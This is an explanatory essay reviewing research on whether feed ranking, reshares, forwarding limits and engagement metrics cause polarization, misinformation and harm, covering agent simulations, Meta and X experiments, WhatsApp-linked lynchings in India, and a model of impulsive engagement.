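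The agents were already partisan caricatures before they met. When asked about the other party, every Democratic agent called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and the Republican agents were similarly harsh about Democrats. Michailidis and colleagues then removed the love and hate lists, the party label and the past vote in stages, leaving each agent's ideology and the issues it cared about. On the same platform, the share of follows that crossed party lines rose from almost zero to close to 21.5 percent (an E-I index of −0.57), the share another team had found among American state legislators on Twitter. Removing the same statements only from the biographies that other agents could see had little effect, so the agents were mostly acting on their own instructions.

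This means that −0.84 reflects the wording of the personas at least as much as the design of the platform. It does not establish the true amount of segregation, because no version of the personas matched all the real-world figures and legislators are not typical users. The wording could also explain why changing the feed did so little, since an agent told to hate the other party will not follow its members whatever order the posts come in. The results on inequality are more reliable because the Gini coefficient is calculated without using party.

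A model with much simpler users shows how sensitive such results are to assumptions about people. In *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026), users hold opinions on a scale and move away from any opinion too far from their own. The platform without curation became the most polarized, because a feed that favored similar opinions kept users from seeing the ones that would repel them. The result depends on the assumption that opposing views repel people, but it is a reminder that an unranked feed can have effects of its own.

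### Ranking on four kinds of platform

Chronological order may also matter more on some platforms than on others, because platforms connect people differently. Posts stay within groups on Reddit and travel from follower to follower on Twitter. Facebook mixes friends with groups and pages, and any video on TikTok can reach anyone. Because real platforms differ in both structure and ranking, Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues simulated all four structures with two rankings, newest first and most reshared first, in *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (2026). They ran each combination ten times, with 10,000 agents and 10,000 steps per run. The agents followed fixed rules rather than using a language model. Every post had a quality between −1 and 1, and an agent reshared a post only if its quality exceeded that agent's personal standard.

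| Structure | Posts that anyone saw, newest first | Posts that anyone saw, most reshared first | Average quality seen, newest first | Average quality seen, most reshared first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Facebook | 8.8% | 5.0% | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Twitter | 7.5% | 3.5% | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| TikTok | 16.9% | 0.2% | 0.38 | 0.03 |

On the simulated TikTok, the first few posts to collect reshares went to the top of everyone's feed and stayed there. Their quality was a matter of luck, and average quality across the ten runs ranged from −0.24 to 0.44. On the simulated Facebook and Twitter, a post became popular only by passing through a series of agents who each checked its quality, so popularity was some indication of quality and ranking by it helped a little.

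Saeed and colleagues' results do not fully support their conclusion that structure has more effect than ranking. When the newest posts came first, average quality was about the same on all four platforms, so structure alone made little difference to it. The collapse on TikTok required both an open structure and a popularity rule, so removing either would have prevented it. The result for Reddit follows almost automatically from how the simulation was set up. The simulated site had 10,000 users but only 2,000 links between users and groups, so at least four in five users belonged to no group and had nothing for either ranking to sort.

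The simulation also measured the spread and quality of information, but not hostility. Its popularity rule, like Larooij and Törnberg's, counted reshares. A platform could write this rule in a line of code, and it did severe damage on the open network without any machine learning.

### What real users see without ranking

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest field test of a chronological feed, which academics ran with Meta during the 2020 American election. They moved a random sample of consenting users to a chronological feed for three months and left others on the usual one. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). Meta could refuse a study design only for legal, privacy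 or practical reasons, and the academics made the final decisions about what they published.

People with a chronological feed spent less time on the platforms than the comparison group, about a fifth less judging by figures in the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. On Facebook, the chronological feed reduced posts with uncivil language (about 3.2 percent of the average feed) by 43 percent, but increased political posts by 15 percent and posts from untrustworthy sources (about 2.6 percent of the feed) by 69 percent. On Instagram, it also increased untrustworthy content but did not reduce incivility.

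A second experiment left the ranking on and removed every reshared post from some people's Facebook feeds for three months. This tested a design feature, the share button. Without its products, political news in the feed fell by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 31 percent. For unreliable sources, then, switching off the ranking made things worse and removing the reshares made them better. People without reshares also knew less about the news, because reliable outlets depend on reshares too. (In private messaging, where no feed exists, forwarding does the spreading alone.)

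These comparisons depend on how Meta was ranking posts at the time. During the experiment, the company made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed because of the election, so the algorithmic feed contained less harmful content than usual. A chronological feed might compare better with the algorithmic feed of a quieter year, or of a company that took less care.

On X, ranking did more to concentrate attention. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts that several hundred users would see with ranking on and with ranking off. The median post had 933 likes in the ranked feed and 40 in the chronological one. News organizations wrote 27 percent of the posts in the chronological feed but 11 percent in the ranked one, while political activists wrote 22 percent and 27 percent. Likes were very unequal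 even in the chronological feed, where the mean was 2,781 per post. But those posts had collected their likes on a platform where most people use the ranked feed, so we can't tell from these figures how unequal X would be if nobody did.

### What real users think

Researchers have found it much easier to detect changes in what people see in their feeds than changes in their political attitudes or knowledge. Guess and colleagues moved some people to a chronological feed. After three months, surveys did not detect that these people were less hostile to the other party, less divided on issues or better informed about politics than the comparison group. Removing reshares did not change political attitudes either. In a third experiment from the same project, researchers reduced the number of posts from politically like-minded sources, which supplied about half of the median user's feed, and attitudes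 again did not change.

The surveys in the Facebook experiments could have missed a change in affective polarization of up to about 0.03 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. That is tiny for one person over three months, but a company that ran the same feed for billions of users over ten years might produce a larger change. An experiment of this length can't show whether it would.

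Gauthier and colleagues suspected that the Meta experiments had a different flaw. The participants had used ranked feeds for years, so switching the ranking off could not show how it had already affected them. In 2023, X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, so the researchers could test the effects of switching ranking on as well as off. Without X's involvement, they paid users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed before the study and 3,759 the ranked one.

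The table shows the change in percentage points compared with people who stayed on the feed they had started with.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
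| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Switching the ranking on moved some opinions, and all the changes in the middle column are statistically significant. Switching it off did not move those opinions back, as none of the changes in the last column is significant, even though that comparison included three times as many people.

Gauthier and colleagues think the reason is whom people follow. The ranked feed introduced users to conservative activists, and some users followed them. Shown in chronological order, these users' feeds would contain 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the ranking off still follows the accounts it led them to. This would also explain the lack of effects at Meta, though nobody has tested it there.

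Another possible explanation is that people who choose a chronological feed differ from people who accept the default, and react differently to the same posts. Those who chose the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more interested in hard news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but the researchers could not adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a wish for control.

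The X experiment is the best evidence that ranking can change political views, and it shows why switching ranking off is a poor test of what ranking has done. It is weaker evidence that ranking causes hostility, because affective polarization did not change in either direction. The shift to the right reflects what one company's system promoted in the summer of 2023, and a different ranking might move people to the left or in no consistent direction. Whether such a shift is a harm depends on whose goals count, though users have some grounds to object to X changing their opinion of Zelensky when they never asked it to.

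### Changing the order instead of removing it

A chronological feed is an imprecise way to reduce hostility because it includes whatever people post. Other researchers have kept the ranking and changed which posts it favors. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) wrote a browser extension that intercepted a user's feed on X and rearranged it within about three seconds. A language model scored each political post for eight kinds of content, including partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to working with the other party. A post with at least four of the eight counted as hostile, and such posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

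The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 participants, and the extension left their feeds unchanged for the first three days. For one group, it then pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91 percent. Those users ended up 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than users with an unaltered feed. In a parallel experiment, users who saw more hostile posts than usual became 2.5 degrees colder. Seeing fewer hostile posts also made people less angry and sad while scrolling, but that difference had disappeared by the final survey. Three-quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few can have been giving answers they thought the researchers wanted.

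A couple of degrees is a small change, and the margin of error for the first result runs from nearly zero to 4 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues compare the change to about three years of growth in American partisan hostility. They measured it only on the day after the experiment, so nobody knows whether it is as durable as that comparison suggests.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) ran for much longer, rearranging the feeds of desktop users on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. The 9,386 participants were divided into a control group and five groups that each saw a different ranking. Three of the rankings had won a competition among researchers. One ranking favored posts with qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and another did this and also demoted insults and outrage. A third replaced some political posts with ones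 that broke stereotypes about the parties, a fourth replaced them with posts that a language model predicted both sides would value, and the last added news from reliable outlets.

Together, the five rankings lowered affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because people cooled toward their own side. Individually, only the ranking that also pushed down outrage and the one that added news had clear effects. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, empathy for the other side or support for political violence, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The effect on polarization is only just statistically significant by the usual test. It is also about the size that the 2020 experiments could have missed, so the two sets of results are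 compatible.

When outsiders changed the ranking with a browser extension, people spent 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. X's own ranking was therefore not the best possible at holding people's attention, since the outsiders improved on it while making users a little less hostile. At least some of the harm may come from poor engineering, which a company could fix without giving up income.

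Rearranging feeds may have worked better than switching ranking off partly because it affected more hostile content. On Facebook, chronological order removed uncivil posts amounting to about 1.4 percent of the feed, while Piccardi and colleagues pushed down hostile posts amounting to nearly 10 percent. The comparison is rough because the definitions and platforms differ, but a sevenfold difference could easily make one effect detectable and the other not.

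Both experiments show that the content of a feed affects how people feel, but neither shows that ranking by engagement caused the hostility in the first place. Some of that content would be in the feed however it was ordered. The remedy also relied heavily on machine learning, since it used language models and other classifiers to recognize the posts. A learned ranking with a better target reduced hostility more than having no learned ranking, which is somewhat encouraging for people who see platforms as a job for alignment researchers.

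### Bluesky

Bluesky, a rival to X, gives users a chronological feed of posts from the accounts they follow and lets them add other feeds, some of which are ranked. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (Nogara, Samieyan Sahneh and colleagues, 2025) covers 56 days of activity on the site in early 2024, including February 6, when it stopped requiring an invitation.

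Attention was unequal from the start. Counting follows made during the study, the average user had 9.6 followers before the opening and 20.3 after it, but the median rose only from 3 to 4. Bluesky's own account gained the most followers, and *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and Bloomberg were in the top ten. These news organizations were famous before they joined, so they didn't need ranking to become popular. New users also start with no followers, so any fast-growing site will have a low median for a while.

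Users shared mostly reliable sources and wrote few toxic posts, which is consistent with the view that ranking causes these harms. But most of the politically active users leaned left, so they had few opponents to argue with. Blocks also rose from about 33,000 to 120,000 a day when the site opened, and over the eight weeks about 288,000 users blocked about 759,000 accounts. The block button, which is also a design feature, may have limited hostility as much as the chronological feed did.

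Nogara and colleagues had no ranked version of Bluesky to compare with, and Bluesky's users had chosen to be there, so the data can't show whether X's users would calm down if X worked like Bluesky. The data do show that very unequal attention can develop on a site with much less ranking than X.

### An experiment on a whole network

All the field experiments changed the feeds of scattered individuals while their friends' feeds stayed the same. Someone with a chronological feed therefore still reads posts by people who are competing for attention under the old ranking and have learned from their likes what kind of post does well. If everyone's feed changed, people might also change what they post. Stray and colleagues expect this would make the effects of their rankings larger, but acknowledge that their design could not measure it.

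Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 of every 100 posts in a ranked feed are hostile. Switching one person to a chronological feed reduces this to 9, because the ranking slightly favored hostile posts. Switching everyone reduces it to 5, because hostile posts no longer bring writers a bigger audience and many stop writing them. An experiment on individuals would measure the drop of 1 and miss the other 4. It could also overestimate the drop, if writers would flood the chronological feed if everyone were switched.

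To find out, a platform would have to assign whole communities to different feeds. These could be regions, or groups of users who have few ties to anyone outside. Four versions would separate the main suspects:

- the existing learned ranking
- a hand-written rule that puts the most-reposted posts first
- a chronological feed
- a chronological feed with no repost button

If hostility and inequality were high under the first two versions and fell under the third, the cause would be rewarding engagement, with or without a learned model. If they were high only under the first, the cause would be the learned ranking. If they fell only under the fourth, the cause would be the repost button. If they never fell, the cause would have to be the users or something outside the platform.

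The X experiment suggests that the platform should also include new users who have never had a ranked feed, since existing users still follow accounts that ranking led them to. The trial should run for a year or more, because Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, and writers may need longer. Researchers would have to record what people see and survey what they think, because either can change without the other.

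Such a trial needs far more people than an experiment on individuals, because people in the same community influence each other and share the same news. If researchers survey N people in total, with m from each community, the survey is only as informative as one of N/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) unconnected people, where ρ measures how alike members of a community are. With 400 communities, 1,000 people surveyed in each, and a weak resemblance of ρ = 0.01, the 400,000 answers are as informative as about 36,000 from unconnected people. That is just enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.03 standard deviations between two versions of the feed. Testing four versions would need roughly twice as many communities.

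Independent researchers can't do this with a browser extension, because it reaches only people who install it, and only on their computers. Meta, X or TikTok could do it, and so could a regulator with the power to require them to.

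## Do messaging apps with no ranking cause harm?

WhatsApp does not rank messages. They appear in the order they arrive, and people see only what someone has sent to them or to a group they belong to. Carney (2022), in *How does social media influence democracy?*, mentions this as one reason WhatsApp may affect politics differently from Facebook or Twitter, where sorting may favor inflammatory posts. If a rumor on WhatsApp leads to a killing, ranking can't be the reason the killers saw it. The explanation must be the people who passed it on, the design of the app, the society around them, or some mixture of these.

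### The kidnapping rumors in India

In 2017 a hoax spread in eastern India that strangers were sedating and abducting children. *When fake news sparks violence* (Chitravanshi, 2018) reports that mobs in the state of Jharkhand killed six men falsely accused of it. By mid-2018 similar attacks had occurred in 16 states. In Maharashtra a mob killed five men after WhatsApp videos warned of organ harvesters. The videos were fake, and one showed children who had died in a nerve-gas attack in Syria, according to DW's *Lynchings fueled by WhatsApp rumors sweep India*. In Karnataka a crowd of more than 2,000 beat a software engineer to death after he and his friends offered chocolates to local children, the newspaper Dawn reported. Another mob killed an official "rumour buster".

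IndiaSpend, a data journalism group, searched English-language news reports going back to 2010 for attacks over child-kidnapping rumours. It found 69 between January 2017 and early July 2018, which killed 33 people and injured at least 99, and only one earlier attack, in 2012. BOOM's *Child-Lifting Rumours* (2018) published the count. BBC's *Social media rumours in India* similarly reports at least 31 deaths in two years. The fear had little to do with actual kidnapping. Jharkhand had the most deaths but ranked only 19th in India for recorded child abductions.

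The number of these attacks that involved WhatsApp is much less certain. IndiaSpend attributed 77 percent of the 69 attacks to false stories on social media, but reporters named WhatsApp as the source in only 19, or 28 percent. Some reporters who blamed "social media" probably meant WhatsApp, so 19 may be too low. But those who named WhatsApp were repeating what police or witnesses said soon after the attack, and these sources could have been mistaken. Even if they were right, the attack might have happened without WhatsApp.

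### What the app made easy

A few years before the killings, WhatsApp began letting users forward a message to many chats at once, and it later put a quick-forward button beside photos and videos. A group could have up to 256 members. Until July 2018, forwarded messages looked the same as ones the sender had written, and the label WhatsApp then added still didn't show who had written them. Because end-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipients read a message, the company could not search for a rumor and delete it.

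India's government wanted WhatsApp to make messages traceable and threatened to treat it as an abettor of the violence if it remained a "mute spectator". WhatsApp refused to weaken its encryption. It told the government that no more than a quarter of its users were in groups, that most groups had fewer than ten members and that nine in ten messages had a single recipient. Those figures describe ordinary use, but a rumor can still spread through the minority of messages sent to groups.

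WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding* (2018) announced a forwarding limit of five chats at a time in India and the removal of the quick-forward button there. The limit elsewhere was 20 until January 2019, when WhatsApp lowered it to five worldwide. In April 2020, WhatsApp added a stricter limit for messages that people had already forwarded many times.

| Rule | Most chats per forward | Most people reached, if every chat is a full group |
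|---|---|---|
| Original limit | 256 | 65,536 |
| Worldwide, July 2018 | 20 | 5,120 |
| India, July 2018; worldwide, January 2019 | 5 | 1,280 |
| Much-forwarded messages, April 2020 | 1 | 256 |

WhatsApp can apply the 2020 rule without reading messages. According to WABetaInfo's *How forwarding works on WhatsApp*, each message carries a hidden counter that goes up by one whenever someone forwards it, but the counter doesn't record who forwarded it. The rule also affects few messages. Garimella and Chauchard's *WhatsApp Explorer* (2024) reports that in chats Indian and Brazilian users donated to researchers, only about 1 percent of messages had reached the threshold of five forwards in a row.

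WhatsApp reported that the earlier limits cut forwarding by 25 percent worldwide. Those limits lowered the maximum from 256 chats to five, so such a modest fall suggests that most forwarding was already to a handful of chats. Two weeks after the 2020 rule began, the company reported 70 percent fewer highly forwarded messages (TNW's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020)). Some of this fall is a direct result of the rule, because a person who used to send such a message to five chats at once now has to send it five times. Both figures count forwards of every kind, including prayers and jokes, so they don't measure how much less misinformation people received.

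### Rumors as an epidemic

Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, tested the limits on a simulated epidemic. They first joined public WhatsApp groups about politics and recorded which users belonged to which groups around a national election. This gave them networks of 362,739 users in 5,839 groups in India, 17,465 users in 414 groups in Brazil, and 8,388 users in 217 groups in Indonesia. The simulation then ran in rounds:

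1. One randomly chosen user starts out "infected", which means that this person shares the false message. Everyone else is "susceptible" and has not come across it.
2. The infected user sends the message to some groups, up to a limit of 5, 20 or 256.
3. Every member of those groups becomes "exposed".
4. Each exposed user has some chance of becoming infected and sharing the message in turn. The chance is higher for a more viral message.
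5. The process repeats until the message stops spreading or everyone has shared it.

Lower limits slowed the message. Melo and colleagues report a delay of about tenfold in their results and up to about a hundredfold in their conclusion, where they compare a limit of five with the original 256. Even with the lowest limit, a highly viral message still reached the whole network. A limit of five only restrains people who belong to more than five groups, and the groups overlapped heavily, with some Indian users in more than 300.

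The finding that limits delay a message without stopping it follows partly from the model's assumptions. In the basic version, nobody loses interest, so an exposed user who doesn't share the message in one round may still share it later. Given enough rounds, any message with some chance of being shared will reach everyone in a connected network. Melo and colleagues tried chances as low as one in a thousand and could still measure how long the message took to infect everybody.

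A second version is more informative because it gives the message a limited life. With a limit of five chats and a 10 percent chance of sharing, a message that lasted 100 rounds reached more than half of the users, and one that lasted 150 rounds reached nearly all. In this version, delaying a message can stop it from spreading widely if people get bored of it first. Among real images in these groups, 80 percent disappeared within two days.

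Whether two days is long enough depends on how quickly people pass messages on. When Melo and colleagues used the real gaps between posts of the same image, 60 percent of the Indian users had seen the message within 200 minutes. In Brazil it took about two days to infect half of the users, on the faster of two estimates from real data, and in Indonesia it took more than two weeks to infect 80 percent. So the same limit might stop a typical image in Indonesia but not in India. The Indian figure may overstate how fast messages spread, because the groups there had more automated posting, which shortens the gaps. The data also came from political groups during election campaigns, and a village's warnings about strangers may spread differently.

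### Why a large cut may not be enough

WhatsApp's 25 percent cut in forwarding could matter a good deal and still not stop a rumor, as an invented example shows. Suppose the members of each chat forward the rumor to an average of R new chats. If R is 2, the rumor enters two new chats in the first round, four in the second, eight in the third, and 2ⁿ in round n. A 25 percent cut in forwarding lowers R to 1.5.

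| Average onward forwards (R) | New chats in the tenth round | Rounds until 100,000 new chats receive it at once |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,024 | 17 |
| 1.5 | 58 | 29 |
| 0.9 | Fewer than 1 | Never |

After ten rounds, the cut has removed 94 percent of the new chats. But the rumor is still growing, and the limit only delays it by 12 rounds, though that could be enough time for police to reach a village or for a newspaper to publish a correction. The rumor dies out by itself only when R falls below 1. At an R of 0.9, it reaches about ten chats in total.

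A 25 percent cut brings R below 1 only if R started below 1.33. The rumors people most want to stop have the highest R, so an average reduction is least likely to stop them.

### Spread with the limits in place

Brazil had an early example of such a rumor in 2019, when its education minister justified budget cuts by alleging debauchery on university campuses. Circulation of old pictures of naked students then rose 950 percent within 24 hours, Poynter (2019) reported, although the forwarding limit of five was already in force.

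In *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp*, Liu, Rahimian and Garimella (2025) analyzed 5.1 million messages from about 6,000 groups, donated in 2023 and 2024 by 3,500 users in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. They could see when a message appeared in a group but not where it had come from, so they inferred its path from the timing and assumed that they had captured 2 percent of the groups it passed through. They estimated that each group that received a piece of misinformation passed it to 3.68 others, over 4.86 steps. For unclassified messages, the figures were 2.85 groups and 4.50 steps. Because the spread multiplies at each step, a tree with the first pair of values contains roughly 770 groups, and one with the second pair about 170.

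Liu and colleagues conclude that harmful messages reach about five times as many people as normal ones. That comparison overstates the difference, because the fact-checker who classified the harmful messages looked only at content that people had already forwarded many times. Compared with harmless messages that were forwarded just as heavily, harmful ones reach a little less than twice as many people. The estimates also leave out every message seen in only one group, so 3.68 is not the R of an average rumor. The data all come from after 2020, so they show that false messages still spread widely under the limits, but not how much worse things would be without the limits.

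The 2020 rule takes effect only after five forwards in a row. If one person in each chat forwards a message to five more chats, it has entered 3,125 chats by the fifth step. People can also get around the rule by saving a video and uploading it as new, which resets the counter to zero. *Don't Break the Chain* (Melo, Hoseini and colleagues, 2024) examined about 10 million messages in 1,101 Brazilian political groups. It found that when WhatsApp had marked content as "forwarded many times" at least once, 59 percent of the copies of that content lacked the mark. WhatsApp has also kept its broadcast and Communities features, which let one person message hundreds at once. The nonprofit Mozilla asked it to restrict them before the 2024 elections (Engadget's *Mozilla urges WhatsApp to combat misinformation ahead of global elections*).

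### Three weeks without pictures or videos

Slowing a false message helps only if the message was doing harm. To test for harm, Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, ran an experiment with more than 700 WhatsApp users before Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Few Brazilians could give up WhatsApp altogether, so the researchers paid a randomly chosen group to turn off automatic downloads of photos, videos and audio for three weeks and not to open any by hand. Most viral content on WhatsApp comes in these forms.

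After the vote, participants looked at four true headlines and four false ones, and said which they had seen before and which they believed. Those who had gone without media recalled fewer of the false stories, by 0.38 standard deviations, and slightly fewer of the true ones. Removing reshares on Facebook had also reduced the amount of real news people saw. But the participants who went without media were no better at telling true headlines from false ones, no less hostile to the other candidate's voters and no happier.

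The average combined two opposite effects, according to *Reducing Exposure To Misinformation*, a summary by CSMaP, the New York University research center that ran the study. People who normally received political content several times a day became better at spotting false rumors, while people who rarely received any became worse. With 700 participants, these subgroup differences could easily be due to chance. Ventura and Tucker (2025), in *Deactivation Experiments*, call the study low-powered, meaning too small to reliably detect modest effects.

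They and others therefore ran a larger version before elections in Brazil, India and South Africa in 2024, and 2,220 people completed it. Some avoided media for four weeks, and others limited WhatsApp to ten minutes a day. *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections* reports that both groups saw less misinformation, fewer uncivil political discussions and, again, less news. Their political attitudes stayed the same, but this time they felt better, especially if they spent the time they saved on offline activities.

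Carney's experiment instead gave people access to WhatsApp groups. Before a 2021 state election in Tamil Nadu, some of the more than 3,000 users in the study received a link to a group run by one of the two main parties. A month later, those who had received a link were better at telling true headlines from false ones and slightly fonder of the party, but no more hostile to its opponents. The effects were weaker in copies of the groups that carried only the party's own posts, so members' messages to each other seem to have contributed. Carney warns that the two parties have common roots, which may have kept the discussions unusually mild.

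These experiments are good evidence that WhatsApp has little effect on the average user's politics over a month, but they provide almost no evidence about lynching. Even if all 69 attacks had drawn crowds of 2,000, the attackers would have been fewer than one in a thousand of WhatsApp's 200 million Indian users at the time. A sample of 700 people would probably not include any of them.

### Prejudice, trust and the forward button

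*WhatsApp Vigilantes*, a London School of Economics study by Banaji and Bhat, argues that people have overestimated technology's part in the violence. In 2019 their team held interviews and focus groups with about 275 WhatsApp users in four Indian states and examined more than 1,000 messages. WhatsApp funded the work through a research award but had no say over the findings.

Banaji and Bhat found that the people most likely to share hateful falsehoods were technologically literate Hindu men of the upper and middle castes, who shared them because they already disliked Muslims and Dalits (people at the bottom of the caste hierarchy). This contradicted the usual explanation at the time, that villagers new to smartphones believed whatever they received. Television news and politicians' speeches repeated the same stereotypes, so a user who tried to check a message elsewhere might well find it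 confirmed. Political parties also had an organized system for distributing propaganda. On this account, limiting forwards would do little, because committed people would find another way to spread these messages.

This is a strong objection where the killings have a political history, as with the mobs that attack Muslims and Dalits accused of slaughtering cows. It is much weaker for the kidnapping rumors, and Banaji and Bhat say so themselves. They found no clear pattern in the religion or caste of the victims or attackers in those cases. People passed the rumors on because they mistrusted strangers in general and trusted whoever had sent the message. (Vijay Raghavan, a criminologist whom IndiaSpend interviewed, disagreed and thought that "vested interests" were orchestrating this violence too.)

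People trust the sender partly because of how the app is designed. A forwarded video appears under the name of a cousin or a neighbor, with nothing to show that it came from a distant stranger. Banaji and Bhat also report that in almost every documented case, people used WhatsApp or a similar app to spread information about the victims, gather the mob, and afterwards share pictures of the violence, which frightened more people. They recommend letting users forward to only one group at a time, at least during elections and other tense periods. This is stricter than any limit WhatsApp has adopted for ordinary messages.

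It may not make sense to ask how much of the violence was due to the app and how much to society. If a rumor reaches 10,000 villages and one in 1,000 is mistrustful enough to attack someone, there will be ten attacks. Halving either the number of villages reached or the share that are this mistrustful would prevent five of them. If the rumor had reached only 100 villages with the same level of mistrust, there would probably have been no attacks.

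The timing is consistent with this. Indians mistrusted strangers long before 2017, and WhatsApp had let people forward messages to many chats for some time, but mobile data had only recently become cheap. In late 2016, the telecom company Reliance Jio began giving away unlimited data, and continued for almost a year. Rivals had to cut their prices, and mobile internet spread rapidly into rural areas. Cheap data may have brought WhatsApp forwarding to villages that already feared strangers. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because newspapers may also have started reporting attacks they had previously ignored.

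In 2018, WhatsApp could have directly tested whether its limit on forwarding messages reduced attacks by introducing it first in randomly chosen Indian districts and comparing the number of attacks police recorded there and elsewhere. This would not have required decrypting any messages. WhatsApp 

applied the limit to the whole of India at once, so a later fall in attacks could equally be due to arrests, publicity or the newspaper campaign it ran in the same month.

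### Whose incentive produced the harm

Unlike the product team in the reminder example, which earned a bonus for opens, no one in the WhatsApp story seems to have earned a comparable reward when kidnapping rumors spread. WhatsApp carried no advertising in 2018, so an extra forward brought in no money. Easy forwarding did make the app more useful, and companies competing for India's young population expected large revenues from it eventually. Still, WhatsApp gave up a quarter of all forwards with no sign of financial harm. The government of its largest market was threatening to sue at the time, so this is poor evidence of what WhatsApp would have done without that pressure.

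Some people who forwarded the rumors told Banaji and Bhat's team that passing on a warning, even an unchecked one, was a civic duty. Others wanted their neighbors to see them as the first with local news. A true warning might save a child, and a false one did the sender no harm but could get a stranger killed. In Korinek and Balwit's terms this is a clear externality, since the victim had agreed to nothing and may never have used the app.

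A better metric would not have helped much, because nobody was pursuing a bad one. Making forwarding slower or harder discourages it, whatever the sender's motive. This also slows true warnings, and WhatsApp acknowledged in 2020 that much of what people forward is helpful.

WhatsApp said that the limits would help keep the app "the way it was designed to be: a private messaging app". If that was its goal, a button that could put a stranger's video in front of 65,536 people was a failure of direct alignment as well as social alignment, because it made the app a broadcasting tool, which by the company's own account it was never meant to be.

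## Do likes, notifications and endless feeds work against their users?

Likes, notifications and endless feeds first affect the person using the app, whereas a kidnapping rumor mostly harms people who never saw the message. Because users chose to open the app and could close it, a company can argue that long sessions prove they like what they are getting. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) tests that argument with a mathematical model of a company whose only goal is to make its users happy.

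### Two selves and a bowl of chips

Kleinberg and colleagues compare the company to a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of potato chips that a guest has absent-mindedly emptied. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away. In the model, every user has an impulsive self, which goes on to the next post whenever the last one appealed to it, and a reflective self, which judges whether the session was worth the time. The impulsive self is faster, so the reflective self can decide to leave only when the impulsive one has lost interest.

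In a simplified version, the user continues after each item with probability p, so a session averages 1/(1 − p) items. Each item is worth v to the user's reflective self, and the time it takes would be worth w elsewhere, so the session's average net value is (v − w)/(1 − p). If the company adds autoplay and p rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the average session doubles from 5 items to 10. Its net value also doubles, which means a larger loss for the user if v is less than w.

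| | p = 0.8 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Items per session | 5 | 10 |
| Net value if v = 1 and w = 1.2 | −1 | −2 |
| Net value if v = 1.5 and w = 1.2 | 1.5 | 3 |

The company sees sessions double in both cases, and engagement alone can't tell it whether it has doubled a benefit or a loss.

The simplified version doesn't explain why anyone would open an app that always costs more than it gives. In the full model, the user arrives wanting some posts and gets nothing from any beyond that. After each item there is a probability q that the reflective self still wants more, so it wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. Once it has had enough, the user stays for as long as the impulsive self keeps going, which adds p/(1 − p) items on average, all of them a waste of time. Here p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self, a quality that Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness. The expected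 net value of a session is

(v − w)/(1 − q) − pw/(1 − p)

If q = 0.8, v = 2 and w = 1, the user wants five items and gains 1 from each.

| Moreishness (p) | Unwanted items | Session length | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 (five-sixths) | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 if the user came | None, because the user stays away | 0 |

As the content becomes more moreish, sessions get longer and the user gains less. Eventually the reflective self, which can foresee how the evening will go, stops opening the app. A company that tried these versions and kept the one with the longest sessions would choose five-sixths, where the user gains nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens when the company varies only moreishness. If moreish posts are also somewhat more valuable, engagement and benefit can rise together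 for a while before they diverge, as they did in the reminder example.

Engagement can be a misleading measure of what users want even when they aren't acting on impulse. For example, a long series of instructional videos keeps people watching longer than one short video that answers their question.

To find out how moreish its content is, a company could ask people how long they had meant to stay. It could also count visits, not just minutes, since longer sessions from fewer visitors would be a bad sign. Or it could interrupt the feed with a break, which gives people a chance to reflect on whether to continue. If many leave at that moment, they were probably staying on impulse. Autoplay removes that pause, and its effect depends on the content. If it lengthens the viewing of celebrity gossip much more than of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. Such a difference would partly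 support Techdirt's point that an endless feed does little harm unless something in it keeps people scrolling.

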